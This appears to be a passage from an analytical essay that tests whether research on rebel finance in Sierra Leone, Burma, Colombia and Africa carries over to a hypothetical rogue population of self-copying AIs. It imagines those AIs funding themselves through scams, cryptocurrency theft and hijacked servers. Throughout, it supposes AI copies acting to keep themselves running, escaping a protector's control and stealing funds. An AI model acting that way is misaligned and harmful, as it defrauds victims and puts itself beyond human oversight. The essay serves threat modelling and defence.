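Siaka Stevens, who ruled Sierra Leone from 1968 to 1985, made this kind of deal with Lebanese diamond dealers. They had buyers and credit abroad, but no citizenship, so they needed his protection and couldn't compete for his office. In his first five years, their share of dealing licences rose from 15% to 78%. In return, their money helped pay for his government.

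The arrangement broke down as the dealers grew rich enough to hire private armies and Stevens let the national army shrink. His successor, Joseph Momoh, couldn't take over deals that depended on personal ties. In 1988, official diamond exports were worth $22,000, while the dealers were exporting an estimated $250 million a year. Momoh couldn't pay his soldiers, and the army fell apart when the Revolutionary United Front invaded in 1991.

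Around 25 ethnic armies had fought Burma's government, and many of them relied on opium income. From the late 1980s the military let insurgents run the drug trade in their areas if they stopped attacking its troops. The largest groups stopped fighting, even though opium production more than doubled between 1986 and 1996. The government took its share partly through a 1990 amnesty, which let people declare unexplained wealth and pay a flat 25% tax. The tax raised an estimated $100 million, which implies about $400 million in declared wealth.

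Snyder's evidence consists of two carefully chosen cases, so it shows how such bargains can work but not how common they are. Graham's argument suggests that they should be rare, because most governments can't openly tolerate an illegal income. Snyder accepts that foreign pressure can make sharing impossible, and gives Colombia as an example. Burma's rulers were already under an embargo and had less to lose. The chain that might apply to AI is:

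earners have income but lack safety → a protector controls something they need *(land)* → the protector offers it for a share → both last longer

The marked link doesn't rule the finding out, because it concerns the protector, who would still be a state or a criminal group with people and territory. A protector could offer an AI population bank accounts, identity documents and servers whose owner ignores complaints, all of which are hard for software to get by itself. Like the Lebanese dealers, the AI copies would have no legal standing and would be easy to threaten. The most likely state protector would be one with little left to lose from sanctions, like Burma in the 1990s.

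But a state or criminal gang can download an open-weight model, run the copies itself and keep everything they earn, an option Stevens did not have with river diamonds. Either would have a reason to share only if the AI population already had something valuable, such as aged accounts, access to hacked systems or a method that the state or gang couldn't reproduce. A state might also value being able to deny responsibility.

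Such a bargain could be unstable for the same reason as Stevens'. Once the population had savings, it could start copies abroad and stop paying, far more easily than a diamond dealer could raise an army. A careful protector would try to prevent this by controlling the servers and wallets. If it succeeded, it could stop the copies whenever it liked, so the population would no longer be rogue.

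## Rebel-finance findings that should not carry over

A state that sheltered an AI population could supply the land and legal standing that software lacks. Several other findings on rebel finance would not carry over even with such help, because they depend on recruits, territory or civilians to connect the money to the outcome. The research on rebels is therefore no evidence either way about whether AI earnings would have these effects, and anyone who expects them needs a separate argument.

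### Easy money and uncommitted recruits

Some rebel armies protect villagers, while others rob and mutilate them. Weinstein, in *Inside Rebellion*, traces the difference to what leaders have to offer when they start recruiting. He interviewed nearly 200 fighters and civilians in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru, and compared four groups:

| Group | What it organised around | Violence against civilians |
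|---|---|---|
| National Resistance Army, Uganda | Shared ethnicity | Selective |
| Shining Path, national organisation, Peru | Shared ideology | Selective |
| Renamo, Mozambique | Money from a foreign patron | Indiscriminate and brutal |
| Shining Path, Upper Huallaga Valley committee, Peru | Money from the drug trade | Selective at first, later indiscriminate |

In Weinstein's explanation, some recruits are "investors", who accept hardship now for a cause that may succeed years later. Others are "consumers", who want quick gains. Recruits know which they are, but leaders can't tell. A poor group has only promises to offer, so consumers stay away. A rich group can pay immediately, which attracts them, and its leaders then have to tolerate looting to keep them. *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* calls this a rebel "resource curse". The chain is roughly:

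leaders have money → people who want quick gains join *(recruits)* → leaders let them loot so that they stay *(recruits, civilians)* → villagers resist, and the group attacks them *(civilians)*

Records of British volunteers in the Spanish Civil War support the idea that recruits weigh money against conviction. *A cause to fight* (2025) found that more committed volunteers were more willing to give up income to enlist and responded less to changes in the cost of enlisting.

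Collier and Hoeffler, in *Resource Rents, Governance, and Conflict*, draw a stronger conclusion than Weinstein did. They compare his result to Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good. They argue that where resources are valuable, opportunists crowd out idealists, even in a rebellion that idealists started. They call this a hypothesis and suggest testing it against national data. Weinstein's four groups are too few to show how common the pattern is.

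An AI population starts its copies instead of recruiting them, and a copy of a willing copy is probably willing too. Unlike the rebel groups in Weinstein's theory, the population therefore doesn't have to guess how committed strangers are or allow looting to keep them from leaving. His theory also covers only groups that try to capture the state, which make up 56% of those that have fought in civil wars since 1945. It excludes groups with no interest in territory, and an AI population living on scams would be more like those.

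Even without recruitment, goals that reduce a copy's income might become rare, much as idealists do in Collier and Hoeffler's reading of Weinstein, although this is conjecture. Suppose that copies differ, perhaps because someone has retrained some of them, and that each spends its surplus on more copies like itself. Under the original assumptions of the growth budget, copies that take in $2,000 a day grow in number by 8.4% a day, while copies whose goals cost them about a sixth of that, leaving $1,660, grow by 5%. If the two kinds start out equal in number, the higher earners will make up about 87% of the population after 60 days.

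But wealth might not affect AI copies the way it affects rebels. In Weinstein's account, wealth fills a group with opportunists and poverty keeps them out. Among AI copies, poverty could favour the best earners at least as strongly as wealth would, because a copy that earned too little would lose its server. If the copies pooled their income, this selection would stop, since a copy's own earnings would no longer determine how many similar copies the population started. Weinstein's evidence doesn't help to choose between these possibilities.

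His argument may apply more directly to human helpers, such as people who rent out their bank accounts. An AI population can't tell which helpers will keep the money, and good pay would attract thieves as well as reliable accomplices. In the model in *Recruitment and Allegiance* (Gates 2002), geography, ethnicity and ideology help rebel leaders deter defection. An AI population would share no ethnicity with its helpers, and it couldn't easily reach one who disappeared with the money. Unreliable helpers would reduce the surviving share, but they wouldn't change what the copies are like.

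### What coffee and oil prices did in Colombia

Increases in coffee and oil prices had opposite effects on violence in Colombia's war. In a 2013 study, the economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas compared municipalities that produced each good with those that did not, between 1988 and 2005. They used price changes that came from abroad, so local fighting could not have caused them. Violence increased more in coffee-growing areas than elsewhere when the price of coffee fell, and more in oil-producing areas when the price of oil rose.

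Dube and Vargas explain the difference by the amount of labour each good requires. Coffee needs many workers, so a lower price reduces farm wages and makes joining an armed group more attractive. Oil employs few people, but a higher price gives armed groups more to steal or extort. The two chains are:

coffee price falls → farm wages fall → more people join armed groups *(recruits)* → attacks increase

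oil price rises → oil areas have more money to take → armed groups move in to take it *(land)* → attacks increase

The coffee finding doesn't carry over because it depends on recruits giving up a wage to join, which a copy doesn't do. Well-paid lawful work gives a Colombian farm worker a reason to stay out of the war, but an AI population can use it as another source of income. Higher freelance rates might draw copies away from scams, which would reduce the harm to victims, but the population would have more money and still be outside anyone's control.

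For an AI copy, the closest equivalent to a worker's alternative wage is probably the rent on a server, which depends on what other customers would pay. A slump in the AI industry could then act like a coffee slump, because idle servers would reduce the income a copy needs to break even. But cheap servers would also help the population's competitors, and clients might have less to spend. The Colombian study doesn't show which effect would be larger, since it measured the choices of workers who could either farm or fight.

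Even among rebels, poor wages don't always increase every kind of violence. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita, worse economic opportunities raise the risk of conventional war because more people are willing to fight, but they can either increase or decrease guerrilla war and terrorism. Rebels use those tactics when they have some support but not enough for open battle, so a group that gains many supporters may stop using them.

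Human helpers do have other ways to earn wages. If a local slump made people more willing to host company laptops or lend out their bank accounts, an AI population could hire them for less. This is the closest counterpart to the coffee result, but it affects only income that requires helpers, so theft from smart contracts, for example, would hardly change.

### Fighting over mines in Africa

In 2017 the economist Nicolas Berman and colleagues published a study that divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and recorded where mining and fighting took place between 1997 and 2010. When the world price of a mineral rose, fighting increased in the squares that produced it. They estimated that rising mineral prices could explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries over the period. They also found that groups that captured mining areas went on to commit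 more violence elsewhere.

This is better evidence than a comparison between countries, because it follows the same places as prices change. The chain depends heavily on territory:

mineral price rises → a mine is worth more → armed groups fight to control it *(land)* → the winner pays for attacks elsewhere *(recruits, land)*

Most digital income has no site to capture. Two AI populations can run scams in the same city without either having to drive the other out. A flawed smart contract does have a location on the blockchain, but the first theft usually leaves nothing there to hold. Higher cryptocurrency prices would still attract thieves, because the funds in flawed contracts would be worth more and more contracts would be worth searching. Thieves would probably race to find flaws, which would harm the owners of the money but wouldn't involve fighting for control of a place.

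A hijacked GPU server is the best candidate for a digital equivalent of a mine, because its memory is limited and two intruders can't both use all of it. Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines often write malware that shuts down rival miners. If server rents rose, these fights could become more common. But the server's owner can remove the winner, often without much risk, whereas an African government may have to send an army to retake a mine. Fights over servers also don't harm nearby villagers, and that harm is the main reason to study fighting over mines.

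The last step, in which income from one place pays for action in another, probably does apply to AI populations. But that is because cryptocurrency is easy to send anywhere, so the African evidence adds little.

An AI population with no people to govern would also lack one of the restraints on rebels. Weinstein argues that rebels who hope to control territory have a reason to treat its inhabitants decently, because they will have to deal with the same people again. The National Resistance Army, for example, had villagers elect councils, which supplied it with food and recruits and could report fighters who misbehaved. An AI that made money from scams would usually lack this reason, because it would rarely need the same victim twice.

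AI populations would not necessarily behave like Weinstein's abusive rebels, because their situations are different. Abusive rebels still need food and information from villagers, and much of the violence comes from fighters whom their leaders can't discipline. An AI population doesn't need food or information from the people it robs. Its closest equivalent to villagers, if it has one, is the repeat clients of a freelance account, who can punish bad work with a poor review. Those clients can also go elsewhere, which people in a war zone often can't do.

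### Commanders who keep their own revenue

A rebel leader who pays his commanders can threaten to stop, but the threat is weaker when they can sell gems or drugs for themselves. Ross argued in his 2003 chapter that lootable resources tend to cause discipline problems in the armies that exploit them.

In 1996, for example, Khmer Rouge commanders around Pailin, a Cambodian town with gem mines and valuable timber near the Thai border, defected to the government with thousands of fighters and continued to run the town. But the Khmer Rouge had been losing ground for years, so its commanders had other reasons to leave. Their own income may have made the split possible without causing it.

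The two parts of the Shining Path offer a useful comparison because they belonged to the same movement. Its national organisation punished unauthorised violence severely. The Upper Huallaga committee, which had drug money, became known for indiscipline and for mistreating the people it controlled. The comparison can't separate the effect of the money from everything else that was different about the valley. Taken together, the two cases suggest this chain:

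commanders earn their own money → the leader can't control them through pay → they want something the leader doesn't *(recruits)* → they disobey or break away

Digital income could easily reproduce the first two steps. If each copy has its own wallet, no central copy can discipline the others by withholding funds. The third step depends on whether the copies' goals differ. If they all want the same outcome, it makes little difference which of them holds the money, and a rich copy has no reason to leave.

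Two copies of one model can disagree even if their goals are worded identically. If each copy wants to keep itself running, they will compete when there is only enough money for one server. Their goals may also diverge if people retrain them or give them different instructions. But copies that want the population as a whole to survive might share money readily, as the expiring servers in Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation were programmed to do.

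The finding about commanders therefore does not show whether separate wallets would split an AI population. An experiment could give copies of an AI separate wallets, with too little money to keep all of them running, and record whether they shared it. Changing the copies' goals while keeping the wallets the same would show whether the goals or the wallets mattered more.

### Why legal crops rarely pay for rebellions

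Ross's research doesn't support the conclusion that lawful AI work is harmless, even though paid work resembles a legal crop.

In a 2004 study, Ross examined 13 civil wars in which natural resources were especially likely to have played a part. He looked for evidence of how a resource might have started each war, prolonged it or made it deadlier. He found causal links for oil, other minerals and drugs, but not for legal farm goods. According to Fearon, rebels did not pay their start-up costs by looting legal crops or oil in any of the 13 cases. In one case, the Republic of Congo in 1997, rebels helped pay for their war by selling rights to oil they had not yet captured.

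Because of how the cases were chosen, they are more informative than a random sample of the same size. If legal crops often caused wars, at least one of these 13 should have shown some sign of it. But 13 wars are too few to rule out a modest effect. Collier and Hoeffler also cite work by Humphreys that associated dependence on farm goods with a significant risk of conflict, so researchers have not settled the question even for rebels.

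Fearon offers a reason why legal crops would be a poor source of funds. To make large profits from coffee or wheat, a group has to control a national system for collecting and selling it, and rebels almost never do. They can still extort money from farmers, but usually on a small scale. The chain that fails to appear is:

farmers grow a legal crop *(land, civilians)* → rebels capture the trade *(land)* → they make enough money to start a war *(recruits)*

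An AI population would have a similar problem with freelance work, because platforms control access to clients and lawful competitors drive down prices. This gives some reason to expect thin margins, but no reason to expect little harm, because Ross asked whether crops lead to civil war, and an AI population could do serious damage without starting one.

Money earned honestly can also support theft. Suppose freelance jobs bring in just enough to run a population's servers and replace the copies it loses. The population can't grow on that income, but it can keep running until it has a chance to steal. If it then steals $219,000, the median cryptocurrency theft in the first half of 2026, and keeps half, it can start about 22 new copies at $5,000 each. Without the freelance income, it would have had to spend some of the stolen money on servers, or it might have shut down before the theft.

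Whether lawful AI work is harmless depends on what the AI population does with its servers and its surplus. An analyst would need to trace its spending, because studies of coffee farmers can't show how AIs would use their income.

### The dispute over national export figures

Collier and Hoeffler's link between commodity exports and civil war is among the weakest findings an analyst could apply to AI. It is probably the best-known statistic about rebel finance, and newspapers and policymakers took it up widely.

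They measured the share of national income that came from exporting primary commodities (raw materials and farm goods). For each five-year period in their data, they tested whether a country's characteristics at the start predicted a new war. In their main model, the estimated chance of a war starting was 1.1% for a country with an export share near the bottom of the range and 11% for one near the top.

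Fearon reanalysed a later version of the same data and found two problems with how it was organised. The original analysis left out any observation with a missing value, so it used only 750 of 1,288 observations and 52 of the 78 war starts. The five-year periods were also arbitrary, since most of the data was available yearly.

When Fearon used single years instead, he could include 69 of the wars, but the estimated effect of exports was no longer statistically significant. It became even more uncertain when he dropped measures of ethnic and religious diversity and of where people lived, none of which seemed related to war in the yearly data. A sound result should hold up under small changes like these, as the effects of low income and slow growth did.

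He also kept the five-year periods and estimated the missing values statistically. This narrowed the gap between low-export and high-export countries, raising the low-export figure from 1.1% to 2.3% and lowering the high-export figure from 11% to 7.4%. When he made both changes together, the effect was again too uncertain to count as established.

The measure is a more serious problem for anyone interested in lootable resources, because it leaves out diamonds, other gems and illegal drugs. It consists mainly of cash crops and fuel, which rebels would struggle to sell in large quantities. Fearon thinks oil explains much of whatever link remains, probably because governments with oil money build weaker institutions than others at the same level of income. Oil also makes control of the state more valuable. If he is right, that link has little to do with how rebels pay for their wars.

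In reply, Collier and Hoeffler calculated each country's resource rents, the value of what it extracts minus the cost of extraction. When they included rents and exports in the same model, exports still predicted war but rents did not. Their estimate implies that doubling a country's export share multiplies the odds of war by about 3.5.

The reply only partly answers Fearon. It adopts the mathematical form he recommended for exports, but it uses 502 observations, a third fewer than the original analysis. It therefore doesn't resolve his concern about missing wars. The result for rents is also awkward for the idea that easy money causes rebellion, because rents are a closer measure of easy money than exports are. Collier and Hoeffler conclude that rents matter indirectly, by encouraging governments to loot public wealth instead of investing it, which slows growth and makes war more likely:

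resource rents rise → the government loots instead of investing *(land, civilians)* → growth slows → war becomes more likely *(recruits)*

Nothing in this chain corresponds to a rogue AI population, which isn't a country with a government and an export sector and has no obvious equivalent of slow national growth. Even with a close equivalent, the result would be too weak to support a prediction about AI, because it changes with the choice of time period.

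The most promising way to rescue the analogy would be to focus on how well defenders are equipped. Arezki and Brueckner (2021), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, found that resource rents were significantly associated with a higher risk of civil conflict only in countries that spent a small share on their military. Similarly, the same amount of stealable money might support more rogue copies where cloud providers check their customers poorly. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing cloud providers, and a correlation between military spending and civil conflict gives little idea of what that comparison would find.

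Fearon thinks that better funding for rebels probably does increase the risk of civil war, even though the share of exports is a bad measure of that funding. He also considers it common sense to try to cut off a source of money when a particular rebel group is known to depend on it, whatever comparisons between countries find. By the same reasoning, it makes sense to try to cut off stolen money that an AI population uses to pay its rent.
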